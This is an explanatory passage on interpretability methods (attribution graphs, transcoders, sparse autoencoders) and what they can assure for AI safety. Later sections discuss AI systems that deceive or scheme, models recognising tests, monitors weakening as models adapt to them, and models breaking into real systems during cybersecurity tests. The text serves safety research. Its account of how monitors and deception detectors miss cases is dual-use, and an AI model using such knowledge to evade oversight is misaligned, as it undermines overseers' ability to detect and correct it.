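Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a latent for Dallas has the value 3 and connects to a latent for Texas with a weight of 0.4. The edge between them is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the only other input is 0.3 from an error node, the Texas latent's total input is 1.5, and 80% of it comes from the Dallas latent.

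The real graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) contains a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents and activated latents for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the model had identified the state as an intermediate step.

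Pruning makes a graph readable but leaves out part of the computation. For one prompt whose answer was an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the input to the important nodes, and one with 55 nodes accounted for 70%.

### Influence that passes through error nodes

An attribution graph that includes its error nodes reproduces the model's output on its prompt exactly, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. The amount of influence that passes through the error nodes matters, because these nodes have no inputs in the graph and nobody can trace that influence further back.

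Ameisen and colleagues measure the effect of errors in two ways. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents and prompt tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without meeting an error. If the output gets 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from errors, and that latent gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from errors, completeness is 0.80 but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

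For a representative prompt in an 18-layer research model, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Using a separate transcoder for each layer gave scores of 0.78 and 0.37. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer chains, so errors can occur at more steps.

When error nodes supply a large share of the input to an answer, the model may have reached it mainly in a way the graph doesn't show. If half the input to "Austin" came from an error node, the model might mostly be recalling a memorised phrase, and the path through Texas might be a minor one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were errors, so they could not trace what had activated the refusal latents. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report from five organisations that have worked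 on the method, also found that error nodes often kept them from tracing the important circuits.

### Planning a rhyme

Haiku was given a line ending in "grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

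Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit". The same kind of edit had no effect at other tokens. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a latent for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end the line with that word in 70% of cases.

This is strong evidence that Haiku can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but how often it does so is unknown. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks latents for some words. A few good latents are enough to show that planning occurs, but missing latents make it hard to estimate how often.

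### Adding two numbers

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has parallel paths. One estimates the sum, using a latent for sums near 92. Another finds the last digit, using a latent that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

Interventions mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the latents for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph therefore captures the separation between size and last digit better than it captures the exact calculation.

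The 6-and-9 latent also shows how easily a latent can be mislabelled. Ameisen and colleagues first thought it detected sums ending in 5, based on ordinary text alone. They corrected the mistake by plotting its value for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but no such complete test exists for a latent labelled "harmful request".

A latent for pairs of digits is necessary because no latent can detect a sum in one step. A latent adds up its inputs and fires if the total t exceeds a threshold. For four small additions,

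t(1 + 4) + t(2 + 3) = t(1 + 3) + t(2 + 4)

since both sides contain the same inputs. If both totals on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. A latent that fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also fire on a pair that does not add up to 5.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. If they used the method on a model and found nothing dangerous, they would consider this only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

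Some failures are unrelated to the quality of the latents. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it cannot explain why attention moves information to a token from one position rather than another. For example, when asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it had copied "B" from the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct.

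The intervention tests are also easier to pass than they look. If a graph shows latent A activating B, which activates C, editing A will almost automatically change B, because the edit adds exactly the direction that B responds to. So only the effects on C and the output test the graph. In an experiment on 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching the first latent off. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared how edits spread through the original model and through its transcoder version, the two diverged substantially after several layers.

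### Why a successful edit can mislead

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an edit can change an answer through a pathway that is dormant in the unedited model. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example of this.

Suppose an activation has three entries, and the model's answer depends only on the sum of the second and third.

| Prompt | Activation | Score |
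|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The model's answers differ because of the third entry. The second entry could affect the answer, but it is dormant, since it is zero on both prompts. Now an experimenter who believes that the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 represents the difference copies A's value along v into B:

h′ = h_B + ((h_A − h_B) · v) v = (0, 0, 0) + √2 v = (1, 1, 0)

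The edit changes the score to 1, just as on prompt A, but leaves the third entry at zero. It copies the difference between the prompts from the first entry, which the model ignores, into the second, which the model was not using. The edit seems to confirm the belief only because the scores match.

Copying the entries one at a time exposes the mistake. The first alone gives a score of 0, the second alone changes nothing, and the third alone gives 1.

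Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in real models. In one case, the model had to complete sentences like the one about Alice and Bob with the right name. They searched an MLP layer for a direction they could edit to change the answer and found one, although earlier work had shown that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks of its role in the computation, so such edits do not always mislead.

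The risk is probably greatest when someone searches many possible directions for one with the desired effect. A researcher who keeps only the SAE latents that change the output is also selecting directions by their effect, even though SAEs are not designed to find such directions. Evidence of faithfulness therefore has to include the unedited model, where activations along the part of the direction that affects the output should already differ between the two prompts.

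### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

SAEs and transcoders seemed necessary for circuits partly because circuits made of neurons were so large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were wrong to treat the entries of an MLP's output as its neurons, since each entry mixes the contributions of all the neurons. The paper instead uses the neurons' own values, before the MLP combines them.

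On the agreement task from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, this change alone made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. A different way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap. It treats the model's non-linear steps as fixed multipliers for the prompt and needs only one gradient calculation. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated that preference.

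Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on a high-end GPU. The finding also weakens the neuron baseline in the experiment with professors and nurses, because that baseline may have had the same fault.

A small circuit can still be hard to read, and SAEs and transcoders may add units that are easier to label. Crowdworkers rated Marks and colleagues' latents as more interpretable than neurons, but those neurons were of the kind that Arora and colleagues criticise. Ameisen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using neurons' own values and ignoring weak activations. Their transcoders were still more interpretable than the neurons and left less unexplained.

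The advantage of SAEs and transcoders over neurons may depend on the question. Arora and colleagues repeated the study of cities, states and capitals and found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer. An SAE or transcoder is worth using if it suggests a mechanism that researchers would have missed by examining neurons, as it might for the planned rhyme. To test this, researchers would need to apply both methods to the same unexplained behaviour and compare which hypotheses are supported by interventions.

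### One prompt or a general mechanism

An attribution graph records what happened on one prompt. If a latent for Texas is active and correctly labelled there, it does not matter that the latent misses Texas in other texts. It also does not matter that another transcoder would divide the concept differently, as long as the claim is only that the model represented the state before naming its capital. Reconstruction error is the main threat to such an explanation, because the part that the transcoder fails to reconstruct may contain the mechanism that mattered.

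A claim about how a model works in general also needs recall and stability, so splitting and absorption become serious problems. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even more specialised latents. Graphs for two of these prompts might share few latents even if the model used the same mechanism for both. Absorption can also remove a general latent from the graph of an exceptional case, which makes one rule look like two.

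Multi-dimensional features cause a related error. Some models appear to place numbers on a helix and add them by something like rotation, but attribution graphs for addition show tables of digit pairs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to training that preserves information but not geometry. As with the days of the week, many separate rules may describe one procedure. A graph can therefore be accurate for one sum and still be misleading about how the model adds in general.

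A further obstacle is that Hoang and colleagues found varying effects when they removed latents. The effects were especially scattered for latents that help a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt or apply a rule given there, which would be expected if the effect depends on the word being copied. Researchers cannot identify such a role from an edge measured on one prompt.

Researchers can support a general claim by testing many prompts that vary the relevant factor. For example, the 6-and-9 latent is also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can calculate the year by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. Replacing this latent with the one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses part of its addition mechanism outside arithmetic problems, which the graph for 36 + 59 could not have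 shown.

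## Which guarantees each safety use needs, and how to argue fitness

Few safety uses of an SAE need all six guarantees. Which ones a use needs depends on what a team will do with the result, and a check that does not involve the SAE can sometimes make up for a missing guarantee.

### Five safety uses

| Use | What the SAE has to supply | What another check can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding leads in an audit | Some precision | Everything else, by testing each lead without the SAE |
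| Monitoring deployed traffic | Recall, and enough precision for reviewers to keep up | Precision, by a second review of flagged messages |
| Intervening on behaviour | Causal effect on all relevant inputs | Evidence of the effect, by testing the edited model |
| Explaining an incident | Faithfulness, precision and coverage on that prompt | Part of the faithfulness, by rerunning the incident with one thing changed |
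| Claiming that a property is absent | Coverage, recall, precision and stability | Very little |

As in the search for unknown concepts, an auditor who tests every lead needs little from the SAE. The testing is worthwhile if enough of the latents on the list point to a real problem.

A monitor on deployed traffic needs good recall, because nobody looks at the messages it lets through. A second reviewer, such as a larger language model, can discard false alarms but can't recover missed messages. Recall is also hard to measure on live traffic. Suppose a million messages include 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, and the monitor flags 60 of them. Reviewers who read 10,000 random unflagged messages would find, on average, 0.4 of the 40 it missed. Developers therefore need planted positives, harmful examples they add themselves to count how many the monitor catches. The monitor doesn't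 need causal effect or faithfulness, because a latent that reliably accompanies harmful requests is good enough.

An intervention must have a causal effect on every input where the behaviour could occur. If a latent determines when the edit applies, that latent also needs good precision and recall. Faithfulness is unnecessary, because an edit can control behaviour through a pathway that the unedited model does not use. Developers can test the edited model directly, but the result may depend on the prompts they choose. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study of sentiment classification in which the same intervention raised the F1 score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 points with another.

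To explain an incident, investigators need latents that are correctly labelled and that the model used at the time. Coverage matters too, because if the real cause has no latent, investigators may blame another active latent. They can partly make up for missing latents by changing one thing in the prompt and rerunning it, or by finding the training examples responsible, as Anthropic did when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian.

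A claim that a property is absent needs the most guarantees. The dictionary must have a latent for every form the property could take, and those latents must fire whenever it occurs. Their labels must also be right, since a reviewer would overlook a deception latent labelled "diplomacy". A retrained SAE must also give the same result. Other checks can rarely make up for a failure in any of these, because a missed case leaves the reviewer no flagged message to examine.

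### What silence is worth

How much silence should reassure a safety team depends on the detector's sensitivity, which is the probability that it fires if the model has the property. Let p be the probability of the property before the test, s the sensitivity and f the probability of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a silent test is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If 100 of 1,000 models have the property, a detector with 8% sensitivity and no false alarms flags 8 of them. It doesn't flag the other 92 or the 900 models without the property, so the probability that an unflagged model has the property is 92/992, or 9.3%.

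| Sensitivity | Models with the property that it misses | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92 of 100 | 9.3% |
| 40% | 60 of 100 | 6.3% |
| 91% | 9 of 100 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 1 of 100 | 0.1% |

False alarms make silence less informative. With a sensitivity of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, silence lowers the probability only from 10% to 8.7%. If the two rates are equal, silence doesn't change the probability. In AuditBench, AI agents found the planted behaviour in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group of models. At that rate, an audit that found nothing would lower a 10% probability only to 8.0%, even if the agents never raised false alarms.

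As with repeated audits, giving a weak detector many chances helps only if its misses are independent. If a narrower latent has absorbed the kind of deception the model uses, the general latent may never activate on it.

High sensitivity also takes many examples to establish. If a detector catches all n of a random sample of planted positives, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is

0.05^(1/n)

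A team that wants to show a sensitivity of at least 99% therefore needs 299 planted positives and no misses. Finding all 14 kinds of behaviour in AuditBench would support a sensitivity of only about 81% for new kinds, and only if the 14 were a random sample of what might go wrong.

A search can also miss incidents because it leaves out the transcripts that contain them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, without relying on an SAE. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that the search had left out, from tests that also had internet access. A better detector run on the same 141,000 transcripts would therefore have missed it too.

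Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding known incidents is a useful check, but four successes out of four are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

### Why one true lead in twenty can be enough

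Audit leads have the opposite arithmetic. If 5% of leads are true and each takes an hour to check, the auditor spends an average of 20 hours per real problem. That is cheap if the problem is a hidden tendency to sabotage safety research. Checking is worthwhile whenever

share of true leads × value of a true lead > cost of a check

The same 5% would be too low if each check meant retraining the model for a week. It would also be too low for blocking users automatically, because 19 of every 20 blocked users would be innocent.

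The check also has to be accurate. Suppose an auditor has 100 leads, of which 5 are true, and the check confirms every true lead but also 10% of the false ones. The auditor gets 5 true findings and about 9.5 false ones, so nearly two thirds of the confirmed findings are wrong. A language model that only judges whether a lead sounds plausible could easily have this error rate. A second, stricter check on the 14 or 15 confirmed leads would remove most of the false ones with little extra work.

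### Why sensitivity to deception is hard to measure

Safety researchers are especially interested in strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. To measure a detector's sensitivity to it, a team needs examples that are clearly deceptive and others that are clearly honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough such examples, for three reasons.

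- **Reflexes can look like strategies.** A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be following a learned rule, with no aim of misleading Alice. An opossum that plays dead also deceives predators without having a plan.
- **Role-play can look like deception.** One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions such as "I snap to attention", which suggests that it was writing fiction and did not expect anyone to believe it.
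- **A prompt can change what the model believes.** When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to talk it out of this. Its false statements about its identity may therefore have been honest mistakes.

The workarounds have similar problems. Researchers can label an example as deceptive if the model writes a plan to deceive, but a detector that only recognises written plans would then score well while missing unwritten ones. They can train a model to deceive, but they still have to work out whether it is pursuing a goal or following a learned rule. Detecting statements that the model knows to be false avoids the question of intent, but not the questions about role-play and belief.

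Smith, Chughtai and Nanda recommend changing the situation in controlled ways and observing how the model responds. For example, a model that is trying to mislead someone should behave differently when that person already knows the truth. Each example takes careful work, and a team would need hundreds to show that a detector rarely misses. Until those examples exist, nobody knows which row of the silence table applies to a deception latent.

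### What safety cases can contribute

Engineers in other fields use safety cases to argue that a dangerous failure is unlikely. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI companies have begun to include them in their safety policies.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. They object that many proposed cases base the claim that a system is safe on its developers having found no problems before release. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not only because they did not crash when tested. They also criticise a proposed case that attaches evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. A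 safety case written to justify a decision managers have already made provides only "paper safety".

Both criticisms apply to SAEs. "No deception latent fired" means that a test found nothing, and someone who uses it to support the claim "the model is honest" still has to explain why a deceptive model would have activated those latents.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) build on Assurance 2.0, a method that requires people to look for reasons their own argument might fail. They also ask decision-makers to list the simplifications in an argument and judge whether each is "true enough" for the decision. The claim that a latent is the model's concept of deception is one such simplification. It may be true enough for choosing which transcripts to read first, even if the latent misses half the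 cases, but not for deciding that nobody needs to read any. Barrett and colleagues add that the evidence must become much more rigorous as the stakes rise, and that decision-makers should record what they do not understand and whether it matters. For an SAE, that record would include the reconstruction error.

A mathematical guarantee is useful only if it covers the claim in question. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a certificate for SAE reconstructions. Leaving out a margin for sampling error, it has the form

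model's loss ≤ loss with reconstructions + reconstruction gap + penalty for unfamiliar latents

The reconstruction gap is the average change in loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation. The penalty grows with the share of new texts that activate latents absent from an earlier sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count the certificate as informative if its upper limit is below the loss from giving every token the same probability. They obtained informative certificates for three models, but the bar is low, since uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has a loss of about 17 bits per token. They also state that the certificate does not cover the meaning or causal role of individual latents, so it supports none of the claims a safety team would make about a deception latent.

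### How strong the evidence has to be

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose grades of evidence for four kinds of claim about latents. The table lists all the grades in simpler terms.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the latent | Selected texts that activate it | The label predicts activity on unseen texts | The label also handles near misses and separates the latent from similar ones |
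| The latent predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Good results on new kinds of data, a baseline with the same labels, and checks for confounders and leaked answers |
| The latent plays a part in the model's computation | Activity that accompanies the behaviour, or an edit without controls | A targeted edit with the predicted effect | Prompts that change only the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
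| The latent can control behaviour | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Equally well-tuned baselines, and tests of robustness, side effects and how long the change lasts |

Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, so a paper can offer strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. The grade a team needs depends on the use. Weak evidence is enough to put a latent on a list of audit leads. A monitor needs stronger evidence of prediction, because its inputs will differ from the training examples. A safeguard needs stronger evidence of control, and an incident report needs stronger evidence about the model's computation.

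The table has no row for claims of absence. A team could meet the strictest standard of prediction for every deception latent in a dictionary and still not know whether the model has a form of deception that the dictionary lacks.

### The parts of a fitness argument

A fitness argument is a small safety case for one use of one SAE. It has eight parts:

1. **The exact claim.** This names the model, the behaviour, the range of inputs and the required level of confidence.
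2. **The operation.** The team states whether it reads latents, edits them or replaces activations with reconstructions.
3. **The guarantees needed.** These follow from the claim and the operation.
4. **The known threats.** For each guarantee, the team lists the flaws that could break it, such as absorption for recall.
5. **A realistic test.** The team tests the SAE on the kind of data it will meet in use, with planted positives at a known rate.
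6. **The best alternative without an SAE.** For detection this is usually a probe on the original activations, and for control it may be prompting, fine-tuning or a simple steering vector. It should get as many labels and as much tuning as the SAE.
7. **Independent confirmation.** At least some of the evidence has to come from outside the SAE.
8. **Conditions that void the argument.** A new version of the model, a new language or a retrained SAE may each require new tests.

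An SAE that finds fewer problems than another method is still worth using if it finds different ones with a reasonable amount of time and compute. But a team that doesn't compare the SAE with simpler methods may credit it with a result that one of them would also have produced.

### One claim that passes and one that fails

The table applies these parts to two claims. The figures in the first claim are examples of what a team might promise.

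| Part | "This SAE is a useful source of audit leads" | "No deception latent fired, so the model is not deceptive" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Of the 100 latents that change most during fine-tuning, at least 5 lead to real problems | The model does not try to deceive anyone in any situation |
| Operation | Reading | Reading |
| Guarantees | Some precision | Coverage, recall, precision and stability |
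| Threats | Wrong labels, near-duplicate latents | Missing latents, absorption, reconstruction error, wrong labels |
| Test | Copies of the model with planted problems | Too few clear examples of strategic deception |
| Alternative | Conversation, prompting techniques, searching the training data | Linear probes |
| Confirmation | Behaviour, training data or a controlled edit | None from the silence itself |
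| Void if | The model or SAE changes, or checks become too expensive | The model, the SAE or the kind of prompt changes |

The claim about audit leads can be justified. GPT-4o's toxic persona latent would have been on a list of leads, and Tulu 3's habit of writing "I hope it is correct" was a lead confirmed without the SAE. Such work doesn't require a complete dictionary. Smith and colleagues point out that a decent approximation of a model's computation may be enough to debug a mysterious failure.

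AuditBench found little benefit from giving an AI agent a list of active latents, and some prompting techniques worked much better. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that comparing latents before and after training is a useful addition to methods that take less work. A team should also test the SAE on problems planted in its own model. If 100 leads produce no real problem, the claim is false for that model, and the team has lost only the effort spent on the checks.

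The claim about deception fails for several reasons, any one of which is enough to reject it. Deception latents were inactive on particular prompts, but the conclusion covers everything the model might do. The dictionary may lack the relevant latent, or a more specific latent may have fired in its place. Even if neither is true, the team has too few reliable examples to measure sensitivity, so it cannot show that it would have noticed deception. An active latent would not prove deception either, since deception latents were active when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a calculation, apparently without any plan to deceive.

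The team could defend a narrower claim, such as "the detector caught 90% of planted lies about completed work and flagged none of these 5,000 transcripts". This claim covers one kind of lie in one setting, with a measured miss rate. A safety case could use it alongside other evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this broader structure. It argues on four grounds that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Only the last depends on what tests of the finished model find. Separate arguments help most if they would fail for different reasons. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.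 That would weaken the assessment of the current models, and also the evidence from earlier models if they recognised their tests too.

Apollo Research ran into a similar difficulty when it outlined safety cases against scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches several arguments, some of which could use interpretability. Each rests on multiple assumptions, and researchers do not agree on what evidence would establish them.

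### How far interpretability can assure safety

Some researchers hope that interpretability will eventually support claims of absence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that developers can currently find jailbreaks only by trying them. He added that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge the model has. Determining everything a model knows about a subject would require nearly complete coverage.

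Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped that interpretability would provide highly reliable safeguards but no longer does. Supporters of this hope argue that a deceptive AI can fake its answers more easily than its internal computations. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda replies that they hold interpretability to a lower standard than they hold tests of behaviour. Interpretability tools also miss things, researchers have no known correct answers to check them against, and models may contain a long tail of messy special cases. Proving that a model has no mechanism for deception is especially hard, because nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

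Nanda still considers interpretability valuable as one layer of defence among several. A weak layer helps if it catches cases that the others miss. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80% of deceptive models, and a monitor based on activations catches 30% of those the tests miss. Together they catch 86%. With the same 10% starting probability and no false alarms, a model that passes the tests has a 2.2% probability of being deceptive, which falls to 1.5% if the monitor doesn't flag it either. The monitor adds nothing if it catches only models that the tests also catch. Developers therefore need to know how much the misses overlap as well as how often each method misses.

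One commenter on Nanda's post suggested a way around the problem of proving absence. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain deception. With SAEs, this would mean replacing activations with their reconstructions and discarding the error. One reply objected that the part researchers think they understand could still carry hidden information, for example in the exact values of the latents or in latents that do not quite match their labels. Another reply pointed out that existing explanations account for far less than 99.9% of even the small parts of models they address. A separate comment questioned whether evidence from a model's internals would convince anyone else that the model is deceptive. An audit finding avoids this difficulty if the model's behaviour confirms it.

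Leo Gao of OpenAI argues that researchers should keep trying to understand models completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares current methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger that reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects advanced AI to differ greatly from today's models, so developers will need to know why a safety method works to predict when it will stop working.

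Gao proposes demanding tests of progress. In one, researchers use each feature's written explanation to predict its activity, replace the real activations with these predictions, and check whether the model still performs as well. This would test labels much more strictly than a correlation on selected texts. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, so they use weaker ones. Gao sees this as room for measurable progress. For example, a 2022 explanation of a simple language task involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while newer work explains tasks of similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the newer work uses models trained to be easy to interpret, so it does not yet explain the models that people use.

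A critic of Gao's post doubts that complete understanding is possible even in principle, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold. Answering one question with certainty would not be much easier, because it would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that could change the answer. The critic still supports much of the research, partly because it may apply to very different future systems. Monitors may also become less reliable over time as models adapt to them, especially if developers train against a monitor's signal.

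Nanda's team, by contrast, has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods that it can test on concrete safety tasks, as Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025. One inspiration was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The team can establish that a tool is good enough for a particular job much sooner than it could with Gao's approach, but it does not aim for the complete account of a model that a general claim of absence would need.
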